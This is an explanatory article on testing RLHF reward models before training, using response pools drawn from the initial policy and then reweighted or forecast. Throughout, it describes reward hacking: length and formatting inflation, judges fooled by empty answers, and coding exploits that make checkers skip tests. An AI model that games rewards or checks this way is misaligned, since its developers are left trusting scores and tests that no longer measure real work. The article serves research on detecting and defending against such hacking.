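# Building response pools that resemble a trained policy's outputs, to test a reward model before training

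## What a reward model is and why the test responses matter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Wrong scores make the training go wrong, so developers want to know how reliable a reward model is before they use it in training. The best responses to test it on would be those the language model will produce during training, but these do not exist yet. An evaluator can instead assemble a substitute, called a response pool, from text that is already available.

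### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system being trained. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. The model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Two responses sampled from the same policy for the same prompt will usually differ. Training shifts the probabilities, turning the initial policy into the trained policy. The initial policy has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

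A reward model is usually built from a language model. In the standard construction, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in detail, developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, r(x, y). They then train the model on comparisons between responses, because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In their running example, two language models answer a question about who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the human rater prefers that answer.

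A single comparison of this sort carries no number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, supplies the link between comparisons and scores. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the training pairs, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score.

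The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 4.2 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt, which is one reason tests of reward models so often use pairs. If a kind of response appears in none of the training pairs, its score is an extrapolation, because no comparison constrains it directly.

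### Training against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses over the training prompts. The second is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). This is the average, over the responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response the new policy produces is ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. This objective has an exact solution, the initial policy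 reweighted by exp(r/β), which is known as the reward-tilted distribution.

Actual training only approaches that solution, in small steps. At each step the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy, so the reward model scores new responses throughout the run, and the later ones may look quite unlike the early ones.

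Movement is penalized because the score r, which the algorithm raises, is a stand-in for the response quality the developer wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced names for the two quantities that are still used. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. It can be human judgement or, as in the paper's experiments, a larger reward model used in place of human raters because human labels are expensive, though that model has errors of its own. The paper connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

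Reward hacking happens when a policy gains proxy reward in ways that leave the gold reward unchanged or lower it. Common examples involve formatting and length. Reward models give high scores to headers, lists and long answers, according to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and policies come to produce more of all of them even when the answers get no better. Rewards computed by a program can be hacked too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards for mathematics usually don't check the intermediate steps, and that the unit tests behind rewards for code are inherently incomplete.

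The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on, but it limits only the size of the policy's change, not the direction. Gao and colleagues observe that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially without increasing KL much. A low KL therefore does not guarantee that the reward model is still scoring responses like those in its training data.

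### One reward model, many accuracies

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the gold reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it as an expectation. For a prompt x, a gold reward g and a distribution D over pairs of responses,

acc(r; D) = E over pairs {y, y′} ∼ D of 1( sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′)) )

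where 1(·) equals one if the statement inside the brackets holds and zero if it does not. Averaging over a set of prompts gives the figure that people report. (The formula ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over one policy's responses to the same prompt, covers that.)

In this definition, a reward model's accuracy depends on D, the distribution of pairs. In practice, this means the model has a separate accuracy for each pool.

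The choice of test responses can change which reward model looks better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that reward model A ranks 90% of pairs correctly when both answers are short and plain, but 60% when both are long and heavily formatted. Reward model B ranks 80% correctly in either case. If one pair in ten is long and formatted, A's overall accuracy is 87%, which is better than B's. If eight pairs in ten are, A's accuracy is 66%, which is worse than B's. Both measurements are correct, but if training will produce long, formatted answers, a developer who relied on the first pool has picked the wrong reward model.

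The right choice of D depends on what the reward model will score during training. Razin and colleagues point out that it scores only on-policy responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark with other prompts or other responses may mislead. Data is on-policy if it is sampled from the policy being discussed, at the stage of training being discussed, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that work on preference training often uses "on-policy" more loosely, for anything from the same edition of a model, such as a checkpoint saved before preference training began. The strict sense is better for testing a reward model, because responses from the initial policy are on-policy at the first step of training but off-policy by step 500.

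*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model trained only on comparisons between the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited training data. No setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so training finds the setting with the lowest average loss on the initial policy's responses. Once the policy has changed, a different setting would have the lowest loss on the responses it now produces. In general, the two settings are the same only at the first training step.

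This argument depends on the reward model fitting human preferences imperfectly. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that could represent those preferences perfectly would be right about every response, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the comparisons would eventually cover them all. Real reward models lack both the capacity and the data. The same reasoning applies to testing a reward model. Collecting ten times as many labelled pairs from the initial policy will narrow the error bars on accuracy for that policy's responses, but it won't reduce the gap between that accuracy and accuracy later in the run.

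### The timing problem

A developer has to choose a reward model before training starts. But the responses the model most needs to score correctly appear during training, and they depend on which reward model the developer chose.

Suppose one candidate reward model scores long answers too highly and another scores confident-sounding answers too highly. Training against the first will tend to produce a policy that gives long answers, and training against the second will tend to produce one that sounds confident. The initial policy may produce few answers of either kind, so testing both candidates on the same sample of its responses could miss both flaws, even though it seems fair.

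*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the same circle in training, where the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines the data on which developers fit the reward model. When developers train one after the other, as they often do for language models, the reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

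Training samples some of a reward model's errors more than others. For a simplified class of policies, Shang and colleagues prove that a response whose mistaken score is below the initial policy's average score will generally not gain probability, so the mistake usually does no harm unless the response was among the best available. But training makes a response more common if its score is far too high. An error rate on a neutral sample of responses can therefore be low even when the sample misses the few errors that matter. Shang and colleagues also stress that a reward model's effectiveness depends heavily on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, so one team's good experience with a reward model is weak evidence for another team with a different starting point.

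The direct way to compare candidate reward models is to train a policy against each one and look at the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold-standard approach because only the quality of the resulting language model matters in the end, but they also call it "prohibitively expensive". Wang and colleagues estimate that a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours and report that teams test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Training large models takes far more compute. Lambert cites the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, for which one extended stretch of reinforcement learning took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. That run used automatically checkable rewards, but it indicates the scale.

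Comparing ten candidate reward models by training a policy on each would take ten runs, and probably more, because the result of a single run is noisy. Casper and colleagues list other factors that can affect the outcome, including the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and various other settings. A policy that turns out badly may therefore have had an adequate reward model. A finished run does produce the ideal test responses for its own reward model, but they come too late to help decide whether to train with it, and they are not the ideal ones for any other candidate.

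Evaluators can approximate the trained policy's responses in four ways. They can sample the initial policy, which exists before training and takes only the time needed to generate text. They can draw many responses to each prompt and keep, or give more weight to, those the reward model scores highest, to imitate how training will favor high-scoring responses. If they have access to an earlier run, they can sample its checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning has already influenced these checkpoints' responses, though usually with a different reward model. Or they can collect responses from other model families, which are plentiful and varied but come from systems the developer is not training.

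Two questions apply to all of these pools. The first is whether the choice of pool changes the measured accuracy or the ranking of candidate reward models. If it changes neither, an evaluator may as well use the cheapest pool. The second is whether a pool built before training resembles what the policy will produce later, and so reveals the mistakes the reward model will make. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second, because switching pools can change the measured accuracy by ten points without bringing it any closer to the reward model's accuracy during training.

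## Samples from the initial policy and the rare responses they miss

A pool of samples from the initial policy is easy to build and shows how well the reward model will perform at the start of training. It tends to miss responses that are rare at first but become common later. An evaluator can calculate in advance how rare a response must be for the pool to probably miss it.

### Drawing the pool

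The evaluator takes the prompts that training will use, or a random sample of them, and draws several responses to each. Wang and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, or 3,200 in all, to forecast how a policy would react to changes in its reward model. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, drew 16 responses to each of 250 mathematics problems, or 4,000 in all, which is about 5% as many responses as one of their training runs generates.

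The evaluator should draw the pool under the same conditions that shape responses during training, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the prompt template, the length limit and the decoding settings, which control how the sampler picks each token. Two common decoding settings, temperature and top-p, matter here because they change how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If a token has a 1% chance at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the other 99%, lowering the temperature to 0.6 cuts the token's chance to about 0.05%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would never pick this token, because it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%.

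Published evaluation settings are often a poor guide for sampling a response pool. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) evaluated models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with up to 16,384 tokens, while their training runs used temperature 1.0 and stopped responses at 8,192 tokens. The evaluation settings suited their aim of finding out what the models could solve, but a pool drawn with them would lack some of the odd responses that the reward model scores in training, as well as those cut off at 8,192 tokens.

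Next, the evaluator removes exact duplicates to avoid wasting labels, but records how many times each response occurred. Suppose that 12 of the 16 responses to a prompt are the same short answer and the other four all differ. After the duplicates are removed, the short answer is one of five responses, although the policy gave it three times in four. The evaluator must therefore weight each response by its count to estimate the reward model's accuracy on what the policy produces. Finally, the evaluator labels the responses with their gold reward.

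Responses sampled from the initial policy are representative of what the reward model will score at the first training step, but they become less so with every update. Wang and colleagues could use such samples to rank edits to a reward model over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of one set of edits had reversed. Many of the initial policy's common responses will remain common for a while. Responses that it almost never gives, but that training then makes common, are a bigger worry.

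### How much a sample can miss

If a behavior appears in a share p of the policy's responses, the probability that n independent samples contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A pool of 3,200 responses therefore has about a 73% chance (0.9999³²⁰⁰) of missing a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Training draws far more samples. The runs that Wang and colleagues used as their starting points lasted 600 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every step, for a total of 307,200 responses. If the behavior's probability never changed, it would appear about 31 times during such a run, and the algorithm could reinforce it each time.

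The evaluator would need about 30,000 samples, or 150 for each of the 200 prompts, to have a 95% chance of seeing such a behavior at least once. If 3,200 samples contain no example, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the behavior's probability is below about 1 in 1,070. A behavior at that upper limit would appear almost 290 times during the run.

Real samples are not quite independent, because a behavior may depend on the prompt. Imagine one that occurs only on 1 prompt in 1,000, but in a tenth of the responses to that prompt. Its overall probability is still 1 in 10,000. With 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the chance of missing it rises to 85%, mostly because the pool is unlikely to include a suitable prompt. With one response to each of 3,200 prompts, it goes back to 73%. When the aim is to find rare behaviors, an evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore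 use more prompts and fewer responses per prompt. (Comparing responses to the same prompt, as pairwise accuracy requires, pulls the other way.)

The figure of 31 assumes that training leaves the behavior's probability unchanged. In practice, early encounters with the behavior can raise it, and experiments by Lyu and colleagues indicate roughly how many it takes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, and the only reward came from a second language model that judged whether the answer was right. Such judges can accept answers that are plainly wrong, and one of them accepted a lone "{" as correct for 63% of the problems.

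Of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses, only 19 fell into any of the 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer the team was looking for, or about 1 in 9,200 for all 14 combined. At 256 responses per step, even a judge that accepted every such answer would reward fewer than 0.03 of them per step. In control runs that started from policies with no added examples of such answers, none of the kinds took hold within 300 steps. To get exploitation often enough to study, the team had to add examples to the fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the kinds that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses.

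By that standard, 31 encounters would be too few. But the standard comes from runs of 300 steps with one small policy and one learning rate, and a longer run or a larger batch would supply more encounters. Also, a behavior that never appears in a pool of 3,200 responses could still occur almost 290 times, which is inside the range.

The effect of a rare, wrongly rewarded response on training depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which determines how strongly the update favors it. The advantage is 0.94 when the judge accepts half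 the group and 2.47 when it accepts only one response. This explains why exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that trained a seeded policy on hard problems and in none of those on easy ones. An evaluator who drops prompts that the policy can't yet handle removes the ones where a rare, wrongly rewarded response gains the most.

Frequency alone doesn't identify the dangerous behavior, because the reward model also has to score that behavior too highly. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's frequency under the starting policy by the judge's rate of accepting it. In all 12 of the main runs where some pattern took hold, the one with the highest product took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only six. The product is better at predicting which pattern takes hold first than which patterns spread later. In three of four further runs, a second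 pattern with a low product before training later overtook the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another pattern gains only if the judge accepts it even more often. Timing is harder to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when hacking takes over in coding runs.

Knowing how far the policy will move helps a little. If a behavior goes from 1 response in 10,000 to nearly all of them, the KL divergence from the initial policy must be at least about 9.2 nats (log 10,000). A run that stays well below this can't end with the behavior in nearly every response, but it could still end with the behavior in 1 response in 10, which takes as little as 0.6 nats.

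### Importance sampling with borrowed reasoning

When a response is too rare to find by direct sampling, an evaluator can use importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the response is common and corrects for the difference by weighting each sample. The weight is p/q, where p is the sample's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the distribution it came from, called the proposal. If the policy produces a behavior once in 10,000 times and the proposal produces it half the time, each example of the behavior will have a weight of around 1/5,000. Averaging these weights over all the samples, with samples that lack the behavior counted as zero, gives back 1 in 10,000.

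The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce everything the policy can. But a poor proposal seldom produces the examples most likely under the policy, so the estimate is nearly always too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful responses, calls the choice of proposal critical and notes that sampling from the ideal one is generally intractable. A related technique searches for prompts that trigger a rare output, but according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds none for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero.

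EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried importance sampling on reward hacking in code. Its researchers generated 1,200 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a faulty program for checking solutions that was vulnerable only to that exploit, and each problem included a hint that a model could use to work out the exploit. In one type, the checker skips all the tests if the submitted code contains a certain phrase. In another, it passes the expected answer to any function that accepts an extra argument. The researchers used a secure checker to distinguish real solutions from exploits. They used 14 exploit types for training and 10 for testing, and discarded the other two because their problems were poor.

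The model under study was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, which the researchers fine-tuned on the training exploits while saving checkpoints. For the proposal, they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b on the test exploits, giving it problems and exploiting solutions with no reasoning in between. When this copy then had to reason before answering, it still produced a working exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually led up to it. The researchers cut off the first few words of that reasoning, placed them at the start of the original model's reasoning and let the original model finish. They call the method reasoning interpolation. The estimated exploit rate for a problem is the average of

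E · p(z)/q(z)

where z is the borrowed opening, p(z) and q(z) are its probabilities under the model under study and under the fine-tuned copy, and E is one if the finished response is a successful exploit and zero otherwise.

For comparison, the researchers also measured the exploit rate directly, with 64 completions per problem at the early checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
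|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They approached the measured rate only when exploits had become common enough to count directly. (The late estimates above one are impossible as probabilities. They come from a few samples with very large weights.)

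The method failed early in training because the borrowed openings all pointed toward deliberate exploitation, while most of the early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the checker. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of real exploits had no word like "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in their reasoning, compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The method is therefore unreliable for certifying that a policy is safe, because its estimate at checkpoint 1 was one in 300 million when the real rate was about 1 in 3,400.

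The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each exploit type, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen type that did emerge has a higher slope than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Openings from the fine-tuned copy gave an AUC of 1.00, those from a fine-tuned model of another family, Qwen 3 8B, gave 0.82, and those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request gave 0.52. The copy's openings did better partly because they were more natural for the model under study. At a length of 100 words, the model assigned them a far higher probability than Claude's openings, and they led to an exploit 18.6% of the time, against 0.9% for Claude's.

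The perfect AUC is less impressive than it sounds, since it comes from only 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it did not. Eight of those ten came from control models that the researchers had trained on other material, so the task was largely to distinguish control models from a model that was learning exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges this, and adds that a real run could produce an exploit nobody is monitoring. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, whereas in reinforcement learning the model would have had to find them itself. EleutherAI had tried reinforcement learning earlier, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

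The method can't measure a trend for a pool drawn before training, because a trend needs at least two checkpoints and the initial policy is only one. It can only estimate how often the initial policy produces the exploit, and such estimates were off by a factor of up to 100,000. The responses themselves may be more useful than the estimate. An evaluator can add them to the pool as a separate group and check whether the reward model scores them too highly, without claiming how often the policy would produce them. The method requires examples of the exploit to begin with, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

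### Forecasting from the most susceptible prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with prompts on which a behavior is unlikely and extrapolate to a much larger set, which includes a few prompts on which it is likely. They were interested in deployment, where a model that behaved well on a thousand test prompts will receive millions. Similarly, a pool may cover 200 prompts, while a training run of 600 steps with 64 prompts each can use up to 38,400.

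Jones and colleagues start with the elicitation probability of a prompt, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. This probability is very low for most prompts, so the risk comes mainly from the few prompts where it is highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n under fairly general conditions. They fit this relation to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger n.

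As an invented example, suppose that the top 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, while n grew tenfold. Another tenfold increase shrinks it to 2.25, and one more to about 1.69. The forecast for the most susceptible prompt in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about once in 50 responses, even though the behavior showed up at most once in 1,000 responses to any prompt in the sample.

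The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

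Sixteen responses per prompt are too few to measure an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. When Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, they drew 100 responses to each prompt, and 500 where fewer than ten prompts had shown the behavior. Exact strings don't require sampling, because the model can compute a string's probability in a single pass. That would work for a phrase such as "Thought process:", which some of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' study accepted as an answer, but not for a loose category like flattery.

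A more fundamental limit is that the method extrapolates only to more prompts of the same kind for the same model. The largest deployments in the tests were a thousand times the size of the sample, but Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of prompt, and reinforcement learning changes the model. An evaluator can therefore use the forecast to estimate how often the initial policy would show a behavior across the full training set, and so how many early encounters to expect, but not to predict what happens after the updates begin. The forecast is also a number and doesn't include any responses. The easiest way to get them is to draw more samples from the prompts that ranked highest.

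### Can training reach what the initial policy cannot?

All of this assumes that the responses worth testing already have some probability under the initial policy. Researchers disagree about how far this is true. The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The arguments usually rely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

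Yue and colleagues argue that training only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They compared models before and after training across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the untrained ones overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. On a set of competition problems, the untrained model solved nearly all the problems that the trained one did. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning.

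The main evidence for the other side is *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, summarize its claim that, with long enough training, a model can solve some problems that the untrained model could not solve even with extensive sampling. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that the ProRL team found sustained gains of this sort on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

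*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later retested ProRL's released models, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 tries at a question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the untrained model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the untrained model had solved. Some of the most impressive improvements came from succeeding more often on problems the untrained model could already solve. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised the success rate with one try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries.

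Wu and colleagues also clarify that "cannot produce" means, in practice, that a response won't turn up in a sample of a given size. Every response has some probability unless the decoding settings cut off unlikely tokens. This definition is also useful to an evaluator, who can usually draw far fewer than 16,384 samples per prompt.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weakens the argument from pass@k. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries has a 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ chance, which is practically one, of solving it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of responses and so lower pass@256 on other problems. The total can therefore fall despite real gains. When the team tracked individual problems, some that the untrained model had failed 256 times became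 solvable, while a larger number that it had solved no longer were. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above its starting level on the harder benchmarks.

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new responses comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who built a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts that merge several rules into one. At the two hardest levels, it solved none of the problems in 1,024 tries before reinforcement learning, but some of them within 16 tries afterward. During training, the model first became more reliable at single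 steps, and merged steps overtook them only after about 12,500 rounds.

The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 tries, while the initial policy rarely solved any in 1,024. All of the trained model's solutions used a valid shortcut. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning combines elements already present in the initial policy. Both tasks are artificial, with a length limit that makes shortcuts necessary, so they show that training can do this but not how often it does.

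Evidence from more realistic tasks supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 tries at each. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, training gained the model 5 problems out of 100 and lost it 1. On mathematics problems that were not part of the training, it gained 3 and lost 3, which suggests how much of the change could be due to chance. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two tries than its untrained version did in sixteen, and *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model learned to solve coding problems it had failed 16 times out of 16. But a response with a 1% chance will fail to appear in sixteen tries 85% of the time, so in both cases training may only have made existing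 responses more likely.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a response can be very rare even when each of its tokens is plausible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models token by token and finds that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the initial policy, and rarely promotes a very unlikely one. Suppose that a trained policy's typical solution differs at 20 points from what the initial policy usually writes, and that the initial policy would make the same choice 30% of the time at each point. It would make all 20 choices only about once in 29 billion tries. Training can reach such a solution because it rewards partial progress, or progress on easier problems, and so raises the probability of each choice separately.

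How much more sampling can improve a response pool depends on the answer to this dispute. Where training mainly amplifies responses the initial policy already produces, as it seems to on much of the mathematics that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested, a large enough sample from that policy will contain the kinds of response that the trained policy favors. The proportions will be wrong, but an evaluator can try to correct them by selecting or reweighting responses. The sample will also contain responses that training will eliminate, including some good ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training is most likely to lose the correct answer on problems that the initial policy solves only through repeated sampling. Labeling responses that training eliminates gives the evaluator little information about the end of the run.

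When training combines familiar parts into new procedures, no sample of practical size from the initial policy will contain those procedures. The studies that found this involved long training, several dependent steps, or both. Their new responses were correct solutions because programs checked the answers to assign rewards, and nobody in these studies looked for responses that fool a reward model. But the mechanism doesn't depend on correctness. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common among the high-scoring responses to a prompt than among the low-scoring ones. With a flawed reward model, the high-scoring responses may include elaborate reward hacks, and the evaluator would have to look for those in models already trained with reinforcement learning.

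## Best-of-n selection and reweighting by reward

Selecting or reweighting the initial policy's responses by reward should make a pool more like the trained policy's outputs, using a small fraction of the compute of a training run. Neither method can add responses that are missing from the sample, so the sample size still limits the chance of finding rare ones.

### The distribution that training aims for

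The natural target for such a pool is the reward-tilted distribution, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. For a prompt x,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ over y of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

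β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so any other policy scores lower.

The formula uses only the initial policy, the candidate reward model and β, all of which are available before training. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. If one response scores β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. Different reward models reweight the responses differently, which is what an evaluator wants when comparing candidates.

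Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling directly from the tilted distribution is impractical, because finding the probability of each next token would mean adding up the rewards of every possible continuation. The evaluator has to work with finished responses instead.

Real training also stops short of the tilt. Wang and colleagues changed the reward model partway through runs with β = 0.005 and measured how features such as headers and length responded. If the policy had reached the new tilt, each feature would have moved by about 1/β, or 200, times its covariance with the change in reward. After 200 steps, the fitted multiples were only 41 to 49. In 400-step runs that raised the reward for formatting, the movement leveled off at about half the predicted size, as if the optimizer had added 0.0065 to β. But in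 a later test, the estimated addition was 0.0029, and zero when the change lowered the reward for formatting. These results don't give a standard correction, but an evaluator can treat the tilt at the training run's β as the far end of a range and try weaker tilts as well.

### Weighting the samples

The first way to approximate the tilt is to keep every sampled response and weight it by exp(r/β). For N responses to a prompt, the self-normalized weight of response i is

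wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

This is a form of importance sampling in which the initial policy is the proposal. The unknown Z(x) cancels, so the evaluator needs only the scores. To estimate pairwise accuracy under the tilted distribution, the evaluator gives each pair the weight wᵢwⱼ, then divides the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs by the total weight of all pairs.

Suppose a policy gives three types of response to a prompt. Plain responses have probability 0.60, a gold reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Good responses have probability 0.39, a gold reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 0.7. Padded responses, which are long and repetitive, have probability 0.01, a gold reward of 0.2 and a proxy reward of 1.0. The reward model therefore orders plain and good responses correctly but gets every pair with one padded response wrong. Under the initial policy, its accuracy on pairs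 of different types is 96%, because 96% of those pairs consist of a plain and a good response.

With β = 0.1, a padded response has 148 times the weight of a plain one. Padded responses make up 30% of the tilted distribution, good ones 58% and plain ones 12%. Accuracy on pairs of different types falls to 25%, although the reward model is unchanged. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the share of padded responses to 91%.

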